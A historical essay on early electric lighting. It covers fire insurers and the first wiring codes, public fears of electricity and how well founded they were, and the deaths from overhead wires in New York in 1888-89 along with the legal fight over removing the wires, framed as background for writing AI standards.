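# Mistaken fears and real dangers in early electrification, and what the record suggests for AI standards

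## Electric light, fire insurance and the first rule-makers

Electric lighting went on sale in the United States and Europe around 1880. Over the next 35 years it spread from a few streets, mills and offices to tens of millions of lamps. It brought new dangers, chiefly fire and electric shock, and many fears, some justified and some not. Engineers, city officials and above all fire insurers had to decide which fears called for a rule, without a long record to judge them by. Their decisions produced wiring codes, testing laboratories and inspections that survive today. People who write standards for artificial intelligence, or who audit or insure it, now have to make similar decisions.

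### Voltage, current and resistance

Electricity in a wire is usually compared to water in a pipe. Voltage (measured in volts) corresponds to the pressure pushing the water, current (in amperes, or amps) to the amount flowing past each second, and resistance (in ohms) to the narrowness of the pipe. More water flows when the pressure rises, and less when the pipe is narrower. Similarly, current equals voltage divided by resistance.

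The heat that a current produces in a wire each second equals the square of the current times the wire's resistance, so doubling the current quadruples the heat. A thin wire carrying too much current can therefore set fire to the wood around it even at low voltage. Shock depends on how much current the voltage can drive through a body, so a low-voltage system could be fairly safe to touch and still burn the building down. Someone who touches a 3,000-volt circuit gets at least 27 times the current that 110 volts would drive along the same path.

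### Arc lamps and incandescent lamps

Two lighting systems competed for public attention in the 1880s. One was the arc lamp, in which current jumps across a gap between two carbon rods and gives off a harsh white light. Sulzberger explains in *Thomas Edison's 1882 Pearl Street Generating Station* that this light suited streets and very large halls, and that companies were selling arc lighting on both sides of the Atlantic by the 1870s. Engineers usually wired the lamps in series, one after another on a single loop, so that the same few amps passed through every lamp. Each lamp needed about 50 volts, so a loop of sixty needed about 3,000. The Brush Electric Company lit a stretch of Broadway at 3,500 volts in December 1880.

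Thomas Edison wanted a light for rooms, and he made an incandescent lamp in which a carbon filament glowed inside an airless glass bulb. He wired these lamps in parallel, connecting each one to the same pair of wires, so that every lamp got the full 110 volts and a customer could turn one off without affecting the rest. With this wiring, the lamps' currents add up instead of their voltages. On 4 September 1882 Edison's company opened a central station on Pearl Street in lower Manhattan, with six 27-ton dynamos (generators) that fed nearby buildings through copper conductors under the streets.

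It is unclear how many lamps burned that first day. Sulzberger gives about 400 lamps and 85 customers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* also gives about 400 lamps, but for 59 customers and after a month of operation. The *New York Herald*, in *Edison's Illuminators* (1882), reported about 3,000 lamps lit on the first evening, and the company claimed 2,323 installed by mid-October. The disagreement matters because turning a count of fires or deaths into a rate requires knowing the exposure, meaning the number of people, installations, miles or uses over which the harms occurred, and for early electric light that number is often a guess.

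Many people judged Edison's lamp by the arc lamp. The *Herald* noted that some onlookers had expected the glare of the street lights. The Edison Electric Light Co complained in a January 1882 bulletin that fires from arc lights had "somewhat prejudiced insurance people" and that its own business would suffer until practice showed its system to be better. The company had an obvious interest in claiming that its system was better. Its low voltage did make shocks less dangerous, but its case on fire was weaker because a low-voltage system carries large currents.

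### Why alternating current reached further

Edison's dynamos produced direct current (DC), which flows one way. Alternating current (AC) reverses direction many times a second. The practical difference was that AC could be used to send power over longer distances.

Power, in watts, equals volts times amps. Suppose a station sends 11,000 watts, enough for roughly 130 of Edison's lamps, down a line whose resistance is 0.1 ohm. At 110 volts that takes 100 amps, and the line wastes 1,000 watts as heat (100 × 100 × 0.1). At 1,100 volts it takes 10 amps, and the line wastes 10 watts. A low-voltage company could cut the waste only by laying thicker copper, and Sulzberger notes that the mains and feeders were already the most expensive part of the Pearl Street project. Edison soon moved to a three-wire, 220-volt layout that needed much less copper, but a station of his type could still serve customers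 only within about a mile.

Transformers allowed electricity to travel through the street at high voltage and enter houses at a lower one. A transformer has two wire coils around a shared iron core. Alternating current in the first coil produces a voltage in the second, and the ratio of turns sets the ratio of voltages, so a ten-to-one transformer turns 1,100 volts in the street into 110 indoors. Transformers need a changing current, so they did not work with DC. George Westinghouse's company began selling transformer systems in 1886. In a glossary of September 1888, Killingworth Hedges called the wires from the dynamo the primary circuit and those from the transformer to the lamps the secondary. If the insulation between the two coils failed, street voltage could reach the household wires, a danger that Edison's customers did not face.

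High voltage and alternating current were separate properties, and many arc-lighting circuits carried direct current at thousands of volts. The public quarrel over alternating current in the late 1880s often confused it with high voltage.

### The lights that electricity replaced

Older kinds of lighting were fire hazards too. In *Invisible but Essential*, a teaching aid on New York's electrification, Mandelstam writes that the city's gas lamps had open flames that could start fires, globes that often broke, and fumes that gave people headaches and coughs. Before gas, households carried candles or whale-oil lamps from room to room.

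The best evidence on factories comes from *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (Atkinson, 1900). Edward Atkinson became president of a Boston company that insured mills in 1878, and soon afterward he tabulated the causes of its past fires. Broken lanterns stood out in both the number of fires and the money lost. His staff examined the mills' lanterns and could not find one that was safe. Designing a sound lantern at a moderate price took five years. Gas pipes broke during fires and poured fuel into burning buildings, sometimes with loss of life, and many mills had no outside valve to shut off the gas. Kerosene lamps, which lit 150 or more of the insured mills at one time, had caused no considerable loss apart from the bad lanterns.

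Arc lighting then arrived in the same mills with bare wires, sometimes one strung directly above another. Fires were very frequent in the first year, though none was very costly. Atkinson doesn't give the number of fires per mill for any of these lights, so we can't tell from his account which was worst. His account does show that it is fair to compare electric light with lanterns and gas, since a mill owner who refused electric light in 1880 kept using them.

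### How fire insurers worked

A fire insurer promises to pay for damage in return for a premium. An underwriter is the insurer, or the insurer's employee, who decides whether to cover a property and at what price. The rate is the premium per $100 of cover. In 1850 Atkinson's company charged from 40 cents for some storehouses to $1.50 for certain mills. The largest policy it would write that year was $30,000, which cost between $120 and $450.

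In cities, most fire insurance came from stock companies, which are owned by shareholders. They formed local boards of underwriters to inspect buildings and set rates jointly. Riegel (1916), in *Fire Underwriters' Associations in the United States*, describes the procedure in the 1910s. An inspector mapped the building and noted its construction, its neighbours, its tenants' trades and its heating and lighting. For many business premises, the board's staff then took the rate for a standard building and added a charge for each defect, using a schedule that in one version had 3,400 items. Every member had to charge the resulting rate. Riegel argues that without this rule, a rival could undercut the rate and the money spent on inspection would be wasted. Critics objected that companies which agreed on prices could set them as high as they liked, and by 1912 twenty-two states had laws against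 such agreements.

The boards of the 1880s were simpler, but they already had power over electric lighting. Before Pearl Street opened, the New York Board of Fire Underwriters insisted on inspecting each customer's wiring. It had only one qualified inspector, Robert Osborne, and several lighting companies wanted his time. According to the *New York Times* report that Sulzberger reprints, Edison's company supplied current on opening day only to the premises Osborne had approved, and the others waited. No statute appears in these accounts, and the lack of the insurers' approval was enough to delay service.

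New England's textile mill owners, by contrast, insured one another through mutual companies, which the policyholders owned. Zachariah Allen of Providence, Rhode Island, founded the first of these in 1835. When Atkinson asked the president of a prosperous Boston insurer about cover for cotton mills around 1850, he was told, "we do not insure them against loss by fire at any rate." The mutuals returned unspent premiums to policyholders as dividends and could demand more money from all of them in a bad year, so each mill owner had a direct stake in the safety of the others' lanterns and wires. By 1900 the mill mutuals covered about $1 billion of property.

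Atkinson freely used his power to refuse cover. In 1878 and 1879 he cancelled a large amount of insurance on mills that would not come up to standard, and he replaced roughly yearly inspections with quarterly ones. He later made automatic sprinklers a condition of membership. He also sorted past losses into ten classes of property and found that claims had consumed over 60 percent of premiums in one class and 10 percent in another. He was cautious about these figures because most classes held so few mills that one big fire could distort the average for years. The problem is worse with new technology, because at first there are few installations to count.

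His book is a company president's account of his own success, so its claims deserve some skepticism. The method also had a limit, which he admitted. It suited mills standing in their own yards, but a city tenant might have a dangerous neighbour he could not control.

### Code, standard, certification and inspection

A code is a set of rules for installing equipment. It binds people only when a law, a contract or an insurer requires it. The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897 opens with a statement that delegates from the electrical, insurance and building trades had voted to recommend the rules to their associations, so each association was free to decline them. Two years later the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies advised mills to write the code into every contract for electrical work. A contractor who signed such a contract had to follow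 the code.

According to the same advice, mills should buy only fittings on the insurers' list of approved products, which is a separate matter from installation. A standard is a published specification that a product, process or organisation can meet or fail. Certification is a third party's statement, often a label, that something meets a standard. The mill mutuals had done similar work on fire equipment from 1886, when their engineer John R. Freeman persuaded pump makers to build to one pattern, which the makers sold as the "Underwriter" pump.

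Inspection means examining a particular installation in person, as Osborne did. In May 1883, Edison wrote to the New York Board of Fire Underwriters asking for a copy of the form it filled out when it approved a lighting company's wiring. Different checks catch different faults, because an electrician can install an approved switch badly and an owner can add a careless extension the week after the inspector leaves.

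Standards bodies are organisations that write codes or standards, usually through committees of interested parties. In London, the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians appointed a committee on 11 May 1882 and published its work in *Rules and Regulations for the prevention of Fire Risks*. The members included the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, and several men who made or sold electrical equipment.

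### Main dates, 1879 to 1915

Earley (2021), in *125 and Counting*, supplies most of the dates for the American code. He was secretary of its committee for thirty years.

- **1879:** Electric lamps light Public Square in Cleveland on 29 April. In October Edison produces a practical incandescent lamp.
- **1882:** By January the New York underwriters have rules for electric wiring. Pearl Street opens in September.
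- **1886:** Westinghouse's company opens a commercial AC system in Buffalo, New York.
- **1888:** Several deaths from overhead wires in New York turn the press against the lighting companies.
- **1890:** Fire wrecks the Pearl Street station on 2 January. Service resumes after 11 days.
- **1893:** An electrical display at the Chicago world's fair repeatedly catches fire. William Henry Merrill, an inspector from Boston, comes to find remedies and soon founds Underwriters Laboratories.
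- **1896:** Twenty-three people meet in New York in March to replace five incompatible American codes with one.
- **1897:** The first National Electrical Code appears.
- **1907:** A census of power stations, which a newspaper summarised in *Electric Plants in the United States*, finds about 44 million incandescent lamps in use, up from under 20 million in 1902.
- **1910:** The federal census counts 120,241 electricians. The Census Bureau's estimate for 1880 is 1,200.
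- **1911:** The National Fire Protection Association takes over the code and remains its sponsor in 1915.

### Four verdicts on a fear

Four terms separate the sound fears of the period from the unsound. Atkinson's mills offer examples that have nothing to do with electricity.

A **mistaken fear** is a fear of a harm that could not happen in the way people supposed. Physics or an experiment has to show that it could not. A lack of recorded cases is not enough, because perhaps nobody looked. In 1900 the mutuals' laboratory was running such an experiment to find out whether rats and mice gnaw matches, as people who blamed them for fires believed.

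An **exaggerated fear** is a fear of a harm that could happen but was much rarer or milder than people supposed. The test is to count the harms over a known exposure and compare the count with what people believed. Atkinson reported that in fifty years no owner or occupant of a property his company insured had burned it for the insurance money, and he concluded that arson for profit was less common than people generally thought. But his company chose its members carefully, so the finding may not hold for city shops.

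A **real hazard** is a source of harm with both a known physical or causal path and recorded or reproducible damage. Oily cotton waste is an example. It heats up as the oil combines with oxygen, and several mill roofs had burned before someone opened the surviving half of one and found rats' nests made of the waste.

An **overlooked hazard** is a real hazard that the public, the experts or both underrated at the time. To identify one, we need to know when the evidence was available and when people acted on it. Steam fitters doubted that a steam pipe could ignite wood, even though one of the mutuals' inspectors had cut a charred sill out of a hotel where a pipe had done so. The argument ended when the wooden casing around an engine cylinder caught fire and caused the largest single loss in the mutuals' history.

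The verdicts can overlap. A hazard may be real while the fear of it is exaggerated, and experts may overlook something the public fears, or the reverse. Each verdict also applies only to particular equipment at a particular date. The mill lantern was a serious hazard in the 1870s, but after the redesign Atkinson could find no considerable loss to fairly blame on one.

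## What people said they feared

We know about most early fears of electricity only from newspapers, novels, advice books and letters. These are good evidence that a fear was circulating at a certain date and of how people thought the harm would happen, but poor evidence of how many people held it. They also seldom record what people did about the fear, and a New Yorker could dread the overhead wires and still walk beneath them every day.

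Some of the stories also come from people who enjoyed mocking the frightened. *When Old Technologies Were New* (Marvin, 1988) describes jokes that electricians' trade papers printed about outsiders, such as a rancher in a Seattle hotel who couldn't put out his electric lamp and stuffed it into a bureau drawer. The usual targets were black, foreign, rural or female. Electricians had no settled social rank, and Marvin argues that they used these jokes to set themselves above people with even less status. Such stories may therefore be better evidence of electricians' attitudes than of what outsiders feared.

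It can be hard to tell whether a recorded fear was a joke. In 1880 the town of Wabash, Indiana, put up four arc lamps, and the local *Plain Dealer* announced that they would virtually turn night into day. A resident wrote to the paper that chickens never sleep in daylight, so every fowl in Wabash would soon die of exhaustion. Others predicted corn so big that farmers would need saws to harvest it. In his podcast *Pessimists Archive*, Feifer takes these as real worries about interfering with nature. The letter reads more like mockery of the *Plain Dealer*, whose editors had arranged the lighting.

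### Telegraph wires and the weather

In Giovanni Verga's 1881 novel *The House by the Medlar-Tree*, a rich Sicilian villager named Padron Cipolla blames a drought on the telegraph wire along the road. He reasons that the wire carries news because it has a fluid inside, like the sap in a vine, and that the same fluid sucks rain out of the sky and takes it to wherever people need it more. As proof, he cites the apothecary's word and the law that sends anyone who breaks the wire to prison.

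This fear was mistaken. The current in a telegraph wire is electric charge moving through metal. It carries no water and has no effect on the rising, cooling air in which rain forms.

It is harder to know whether Sicilian villagers believed it. *Wired Fears*, a history of science essay from Shells and Pebbles, argues that some probably did, because Verga belonged to a literary movement that tried to show how poor people really thought and spoke. But opinion is divided even within the novel. The essay counts Don Silvestro, the town clerk, among the superstitious, though its quotation skips the lines in which he hears the theory and cackles like a hen. He goes quiet only after Cipolla brings up the apothecary and the law. Another neighbour then proposes burning the telegraph posts, and nobody listens to him.

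A similar idea appeared outside fiction. When snow fell on St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, in January 1852, at least one elderly resident believed the cold had travelled from the North along the telegraph wires. He feared that if the companies kept stringing wire, the bayous would stay frozen and the sugar planters would have to move to South America. Abbeville Now, a local newspaper, retells the story from that month's *Planters' Banner*. A telegraph wire can't carry cold from one state to the next because, although metal conducts heat, a thin wire takes on the temperature of the surrounding air within a foot or so.

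### Eyes and complexions

Fears for the eyes began with the arc lamp, and they had some basis. In his 1878 essay *A Plea for Gas Lamps*, Robert Louis Stevenson called the new street light "horrible, unearthly, obnoxious to the human eye." He mainly disliked the look of it, but the historian David Nye says in BackStory's *Electric Feel* that the arc lamps at early world's fairs were too bright to look at. A bare arc also gives off ultraviolet light, which at close range can burn the surface of the eye and redden the skin. The dose falls with the square of the distance, and a glass globe stops most of the ultraviolet, so people passing under a street lamp ran little risk. Edison's bulb was about as bright as a gas jet and gave off almost no ultraviolet, so anyone who expected it to injure the eyes as a bare arc could was mistaken.

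Worries about the complexion seem to have been mostly about appearance. Moore (2020), in *Electric Lighting*, writes that women in Victorian England had "very real concerns" about what new kinds of lighting would do to their health and beauty. Her main source is *The Art of Decoration* (1881), an advice book by Mary Eliza Haweis, who wanted light to come from one place, as sunlight does, so that the face kept its natural shadows. The colour and direction of a lamp's light do change how skin looks, without affecting the skin itself.

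However, the light Haweis condemned was gas, which she called the least healthy and least becoming of all. She liked wax candles best and looked forward to electric light because it would brighten a large room without heating it. Some of her readers may have disagreed, but her book is weak evidence that they feared electricity.

### Electricity dripping from the sockets

The American writer James Thurber gave the best-known account of the fear that electricity could leak in his comic memoir *My Life and Hard Times* (1933). He wrote that his grandmother spent her last years suspecting that electricity dripped invisibly out of empty sockets if the wall switch was left on. She went around screwing in bulbs, and if one lit up she hurried to turn off the switch.

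Gas does behave this way, and anyone who had grown up with it had good reason to check for open taps. But electric current flows only around a complete circuit, and an air gap breaks the circuit in an empty socket. At ordinary pressure, air won't break down and conduct below about 330 volts, however small the gap, and household circuits ran at about 110. An empty socket therefore leaked no current and added nothing to the bill. But a finger in the socket could bridge the gap, and even a household voltage can kill.

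The story is weak evidence of what people believed, because Thurber turned family incidents into farce. Library of America's *James Thurber, “The Night the Bed Fell”* quotes his mother telling a reporter, "Jamie always did exaggerate." The memoir still suggests that Thurber expected readers in 1933 to recognise the fear and find it funny.

### Death at the front door

In the autumn of 1889, New York newspapers and magazines expressed a different fear, that everyday objects could kill anyone who touched them. On 3 December the *Tribune* published Edison's opinion that a doorknob, a railing or a gas fixture might become deadly at any moment. *Harper's Weekly* warned on 14 December that a man ringing a doorbell or leaning on a lamp post "might be struck dead any instant". The *Evening Post* remarked, "One scarcely ventures to put a latch key into his own door."

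These warnings were partly true. In October a telegraph lineman named John Feeks had died in front of a lunchtime crowd after grabbing a wire that should have been harmless but had touched a high-voltage lighting wire some blocks away. A telephone wire running into someone's parlour could become deadly in the same way.

Still, several things had to happen together for someone to be electrocuted on a doorstep. The insulation on a lighting wire had to fail where it met another wire, and that other wire had to lead to metal within reach. The person had to touch the metal while standing on something conductive, such as wet stone. Because a lighting circuit was a closed loop, the current also needed a way back into it from the ground, which usually meant a second fault elsewhere on the line. Old wires were already falling down in New York by then, so a second fault was plausible.

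The risk depended largely on the object. An iron arc-lamp post carried a high-voltage wire, and one worn patch of insulation could make the whole post live. A telephone wire might run beside lighting wires for long distances before it entered a house. Both were real hazards, though much rarer than *Harper's* implied. Electric doorbells usually ran on a small battery with wires that never left the building, so street current could reach the button only if there was also a fault indoors. The fear of latchkeys was close to mistaken, because a brass lock in a wooden door normally touched no wire and was dangerous only if a stray one lay against it.

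*Harper's* also told its readers that nearly every wire they saw outdoors was thick enough to carry a deadly current. This was true but misleading. A tenth of an amp through the chest can kill, and a thin telegraph wire can easily carry that much, but most telegraph wires were not touching anything that could supply it at a dangerous voltage.

Officials shared the alarm. On 10 October, the day before Feeks died, the New York Sun's *Mayor Grant Right* reported that the mayor believed no insulation could make an electric wire safe, and that Edison agreed.

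What ordinary people did is less certain. According to *Wired Fears*, the *World* reported in January 1890 that frightened citizens were destroying their telephones and throwing them away, as though the wires led "straight to the river of death". Feifer quotes the same phrase in a passage about building owners who cut down the wires hanging from their houses. Smashing a telephone was much more drastic than cutting down a dangling wire, which was often sensible. The telephone company's subscriber lists would be better evidence than either retelling.

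*A Mighty Cobweb* (Kay, 2020) recounts that a British House of Commons committee had looked into overhead wires four years earlier, in 1885, and concluded that the danger to the public had been greatly exaggerated. A telephone company's representative told it that people's nervousness grew "just in proportion as their ignorance is dense". But a surveyor from Manchester had seen a wire snap in a main street and spring into three or four coils, which could have caught a passer-by around the neck. The committee was studying telephone and telegraph wires, whose main danger was falling, so its conclusion could not settle whether a city was safe once wires carrying thousands of volts ran alongside them.

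### Heart disease and secret electrocution

One expert quoted during the New York scare warned that electricity could kill people in their homes as they closed a door or turned on the gas. The expert added that many sudden deaths blamed on heart disease had probably happened this way.

Part of this is medically possible. Electric shock often kills by ventricular fibrillation, an uncoordinated quivering of the heart that stops circulation and leaves no visible trace. Household voltage through wet skin may not even leave a burn, so a doctor could mistake an electrocution for heart failure.

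The high voltages that New Yorkers feared usually left marks on the body. *The Electric Scare in New York*, a newspaper report of early 1890, describes the post-mortem of a man who had been cutting a wire. He had burns on his palm, where the current had entered through his nippers, and on his forearm, where it had left. The examiners also found many small haemorrhages in his heart and lungs and considered them typical of electrocution, though doctors now know that they can occur in other kinds of sudden death too.

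The expert probably exaggerated how often electrocutions were mistaken for heart disease, because a doorknob that had killed one person would usually have stayed live and shocked whoever came to help. A few electrocutions may well have passed for heart disease, but the expert said only that "many" were likely, without evidence such as a comparison of sudden deaths in streets with and without electric wires.

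### Who gained from the fear

Historians often say that gas companies spread fear of electricity to protect their business. Moore, for example, refers to a "rhetoric of fear promoted by the gas companies", but she cites no gas company as a source.

Gay and Yeaman made a fuller accusation in an 1899 textbook on electricity supply. They wrote that gas interests had done all they could to prejudice the public and that "the wildest rumours" had gone around. Gooday (2008) opens *Electricity as Danger*, a chapter of *Domesticating Electricity*, with this passage. Gay and Yeaman sided with the electrical industry and were writing almost twenty years after the events. The only example in the passage is an accident on Lord Salisbury's estate, which they say people used as an object lesson against electricity.

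That accident was real. Gooday's *Electricity as Safety*, another chapter of the book, cites an 1881 *Manchester Guardian* report that someone had died there after touching electric wires. The newspaper mentioned the death alongside several small fires at an electrical exhibition in Paris. It wanted the public to learn enough to bring electricity into their homes safely, so people outside the gas industry also treated the death as a warning.

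The gas industry's own press offers some support for the charge. The Journal of Gas Lighting published *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* on 13 December 1881 and another report on the subject five weeks later. But the journal had also compared the two lights on cost and beauty in *Electricity versus Gas* that October, and had questioned the credibility of Edison's system in *The Great Edison Scare* (1880). An editorial that the Irish Times has reprinted as *April 14th, 1882* describes gas companies congratulating themselves that nobody could distribute electric light over a large area, a belief that gave them more reason for complacency than for scaremongering.

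The gas industry clearly had a motive, and its trade journal did write about the dangers of electricity. But the journal's likely readers were people in the gas business, so this evidence falls well short of showing a campaign to frighten householders.

There is clearer evidence that Edison's side publicized the dangers of competing products. In 1887 the Edison Electric Light Company published a *Warning* that reprinted reports of deaths from its competitors' high-voltage alternating current. On 29 October 1889 William Marks, an Edison ally in Philadelphia, sent Edison a pamphlet on the danger of electric lights and "the harmlessness of the Edison current". In the same letter, he promised a medical report on the poisonous properties of gas.

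Others made money from fear without selling lamps. According to the Wellcome Collection's *The current that kills*, John Munro's popular book *The Romance of Electricity* (1893) devoted a dozen pages to graphic accounts of electrocutions. Some people also profited by calming fears. Arthur Guy wrote his 1889 handbook on electric light partly to "allay the fears and conquer the prejudices" of people who hesitated to adopt it, but he didn't say how many such people there were.

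### What historians make of it

Sullivan (1995) argues in *Fearing electricity* that Americans in the late nineteenth century wanted electric light but also feared that electricity would hurt them. They felt that they had no control over how fast it came. He objects to the common picture of the period as a time of enthusiasm for technology. In New York the fear peaked with the accidents of 1889, but even then most New Yorkers found it impossible to give electricity up.

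Gooday finds more uncertainty than panic in British homes. Householders wanted to know what electricity was, and nobody gave them a settled answer. They also cared what it looked like and what it would lead to. In the book's conclusion, he observes that male experts assured the public that electricity was safer and pleasanter than gas, and that some householders only partly believed them. Some kept their gas and paraffin lamps until they died. In a later essay, *Rethinking the Agency of Women in Energy Management*, he argues that people actively weighed gas against electricity, and that ignorance does not explain their choices.

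Popular accounts more often treat the fear as foolish. *Wired Fears* describes the New Yorkers of 1890 as paranoid and irrational. Feifer's podcast is mostly about past panics over new technology, but electricity did not fit that pattern well. Adam Allerhand, a retired chemist who has written a history of electric lighting, told him that people had not been afraid of alternating current at all. The episode points out that customers kept buying it, and Feifer concludes that people instead feared high-voltage wires in the street, which were a real problem.

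Sales are useful evidence because they record what people did. Edison's Pearl Street station had 513 customers by the end of 1883, several times as many as in its first weeks, so fear clearly didn't stop everyone. But most of the people who walked under the wires had not chosen electricity. Kay makes a similar point about Britain, where everybody had to live with new wires that only a minority used.

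Slow sales of electricity don't prove fear either. By one estimate Moore cites, gas companies had 68 percent of the combined gas and electricity market in the United States around 1890, and almost all of it in England and Wales. A British household might have stayed with gas because of the price, or because no electric company served its street.

Sullivan's account fits New York in 1889 best, because it explains how people could fear the wires and still use the lights. Gooday's fits the British home, where most people had not yet had to decide about electricity. It is fair to call the fears about the telegraph and the rain foolish, but unfair to say the same of someone who kept away from an iron lamp post in New York that winter.

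## Deaths from electric wires in New York

New York's alarm of 1889 arose from a series of deaths that had begun eighteen months earlier. Newspapers used the deaths to warn readers about doorbells and latchkeys, but the deaths are better evidence than the warnings because in several cases we can trace the current from the wire through the body. They prove that the overhead wires were a real hazard but not how large it was, and the city had to act before anyone had worked that out.

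### How an arc-light circuit could kill

Current could flow from an arc-light loop through a person only if it had a path back to the loop. Worn insulation elsewhere on the line, such as at a wet pole, provided that path through the ground.

The strength of the shock depended on how many lamps lay between the person and the fault. Harold P. Brown, a New York electrical engineer who would soon lead a campaign against alternating current, explained this in a letter to the New York Post on 5 June 1888. (The Edison archive misdates it by a year, as *Letter from Harold P Brown to New York Post, June 5th, 1889*.) Each lamp added about 50 volts, so someone two lamps away from the fault would get about 100 volts, and someone thirty lamps away about 1,500. The same circuit could therefore give one man a survivable shock and kill another a few streets away.

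Linemen faced a second danger even when the circuit had no fault. If a man cut a live loop and held both ends, his body completed the circuit. He received the dynamo's full voltage, plus a surge from the magnetic energy stored in its coils. According to Brown, every reported death from arc lighting had happened in one of these two ways.

### Three deaths in the spring of 1888

On 15 April 1888 a fifteen-year-old named Moses or Meyer Streiffer took hold of a broken telegraph wire hanging over East Broadway and died at once. The wire had touched a lighting line of the United States Illuminating Company, one of the city's main arc-light firms. The current ran from that line into the telegraph wire, through the boy to the damp street, and back to the circuit through a fault elsewhere. At least two things had gone wrong: nobody had removed the broken telegraph wire, and the lighting company's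 insulation had failed. Broken wires were common, since about a third of the overhead wires belonged to defunct companies.

Streiffer was a Romanian immigrant who sold collar buttons and combs from a tray to help support his mother and eight brothers and sisters. Mandelstam reprints an editorial that the *New-York Tribune* published two days later, which said, "It is almost a pity that it wasn't a millionaire". The *Tribune* thought that a prominent victim might have got the wires buried.

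A clerk named Witte died about two weeks after Streiffer, in front of 200 Bowery. According to Brown, he touched a piece of metal that had accidentally become live while also touching a conductor that led to the ground. Insulation had again failed, but this time the current had escaped into something other than a wire. On 11 May William Murray, a lineman for the Brush company, died at 616 Broadway while cutting a live line. The current may have passed through him across the cut or from the wire to the ground.

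Brown blamed the three deaths on what he called "pulsating" current, though later accounts often blame alternating current for all of them. Pulsating current is a rough kind of direct current that rises and falls but always flows in the same direction. Many arc-light dynamos produced it because the rotating switch that collected their current had too few segments to smooth it out. Edison estimated that the output of a 2,000-volt machine varied between about 1,700 and 2,000 volts. Brown thought it almost certain that Streiffer and Witte had died on circuits where the company had joined two or more dynamos in series, which more than doubled the danger.

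Brown is a credible witness on this point because it did not help his case. In the same letter he calls alternating current "damnable" and demands a 300-volt limit on it, so he had every reason to blame two deaths on it. He didn't say which current killed Murray, but Brush's arc dynamos also produced direct current. The confusion persists in later accounts. *New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes, 2004) describes the arc lights of 1889 as running on high-voltage alternating current, which was true of some circuits at most.

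The insulation was poor on both kinds of circuit. Companies claimed to use the wire that fire underwriters required, which was covered in cotton and paint. Brown wrote that the paint dried out after a few months outdoors, other wires soon rubbed the cotton away, and the covering hardly insulated at all in rain. Electricians called the wire "undertaker's wire". The insurers' approval may have reassured people about a danger that the covering could not prevent.

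### John Feeks and the autumn of 1889

A worse series of deaths came the next year. In *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison, October 22nd, 1889*, Brown listed six deaths in New York between 8 September and 11 October. The victims included a superintendent of the East River lighting company and four linemen. The sixth was Giuseppe Mazza, a fruit dealer, who died when the display he was using touched an overhead line. Brown attributed Mazza's death to alternating current from a United States Illuminating Company station.

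The last name on the list was John Feeks, who worked for the telegraph company Western Union. On 11 October he climbed among the wires at Chambers and Centre Streets, near City Hall, to work on telegraph lines that normally carried low voltages. He grasped one with his bare right hand. The line had touched a high-voltage lighting wire many blocks away, and the current crossed his body and left through the steel-studded boot on his left foot. His body hung in the wires for most of an hour while thousands watched. One of them, the editor Joseph Clarke of the *Morning Journal*, wrote to Edison the same day that the death would make anything Edison had to say "most opportune" (*Letter from Joseph Ignatius Constantine Clarke, New York Journal*).

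The failure clearly involved crossed wires and a lighting wire whose insulation did not protect the telegraph wire it touched. Which type of current killed Feeks is less clear, because nobody established whose circuit it was. Brown listed it as alternating current. Westinghouse apparently blamed direct current, since an anonymous satire filed in the Edison archive with a *Telegram from Samuel Insull to Alfred Ord Tate* mocks him for it. Both sides had a commercial interest in the answer. The United States company's lines ran nearby, and if Brown was right about Mazza, some of them carried alternating current. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that alternating current killed Feeks.

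A man died that winter when a show-case he was handling became live, and the post-mortem found burns on his foot. According to the Te Aroha News, a New Zealand paper, a nail had worked through the sole of his boot and touched an iron grating in the pavement. The current had passed through the show-case, the man and the nail into the ground. He might have lived if his boot had been sound and dry. Small differences like this help explain why a fault could shock several people harmlessly before it killed one. The satire says the case had hit a Brush lamp, which would suggest direct current, but a satire is a weak source.

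### A burial law without enough tunnels

New York had required companies to bury their wires long before Feeks died. The best account of why they hadn't is Van Brunt's 1889 court ruling in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant*. In 1884 the state legislature ordered every telegraph, telephone and lighting wire in its largest cities underground by 1 November 1885. Nobody could comply, because the streets had no conduits for the wires. An 1885 law created commissioners to approve or design conduits, which New Yorkers called subways. In 1887 the legislature transferred these powers to a Board of Electrical Control that included the mayor. Once a street's conduits were ready, the board could give a company 90 days to move its wires.

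By the autumn of 1889 the two largest arc-light companies still had too few conduits for their wires, and the board had not allowed them to build conduits to their own plans. The companies also had little wish to hurry. Putting up poles cost much less than digging trenches and insulating buried lines, according to CUNY's history of the city's wires. The same history recounts that after the blizzard of March 1888 brought down poles all over the city, the Brush company threatened to leave New York if it had to bury its wires. Western Union challenged the burial laws in federal court and lost on 15 April 1889, when the Circuit Court accepted the laws as a valid police regulation in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Mayor of the City of New York*.

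The delay may have made the old wires more dangerous. Companies needed the board's permission to repair them, and they complained that the board had refused it for no good reason. Van Brunt was unsympathetic, because the companies could have asked a court to order the permits but never had, and by their own complaint the board had agreed in August 1889 to let them replace worn wire. He thought they had used the board's rules as an excuse to avoid spending money. He was probably right, but the law had also given them a reason not to re-insulate wires that were supposed to come down soon.

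### The blackout and the wire cutters

On 8 October 1889 a live wire killed Charles Erdmann, another of the linemen on Brown's list. Mayor Hugh Grant asked the board to have every badly insulated wire removed immediately. The board declined, according to NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid*. On 9 October it passed a resolution ordering lighting companies to stop using their overhead wires until its expert had certified them as safe.

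Feeks died two days later. On 12 October Grant ordered Thomas Gilroy, the commissioner of public works, to take down the badly insulated lighting wires the expert picked out. On the 14th the Brush and United States companies shut off their current on the mayor's orders, leaving more than 1,000 arc lamps dark that evening.

Gilroy's men began cutting wires, and the companies went to court, saying that the crews were removing long stretches of sound wire along with the bad. A judge forbade Gilroy to touch any wire that had no conduit ready for it, unless he first gave written notice of each defect and a reasonable time for repairs. That December an appeal court overturned the injunction. Van Brunt, the presiding justice, wrote that "human life is more sacred than the forms of legal procedure". The companies had admitted that their wires were deadly unless perfectly insulated, and the evidence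 showed that many had hardly any insulation left.

The court based this ruling on the common-law rule that anyone may remove a public nuisance that endangers life. Popular accounts often describe the ruling as a victory for the burial law, which was much newer. Van Brunt held that neither the board's resolution nor the mayor's order had given Gilroy any authority, and that he needed none. The same rule let him remove only what was dangerous, so the companies could keep safe overhead wires until the conduits were ready.

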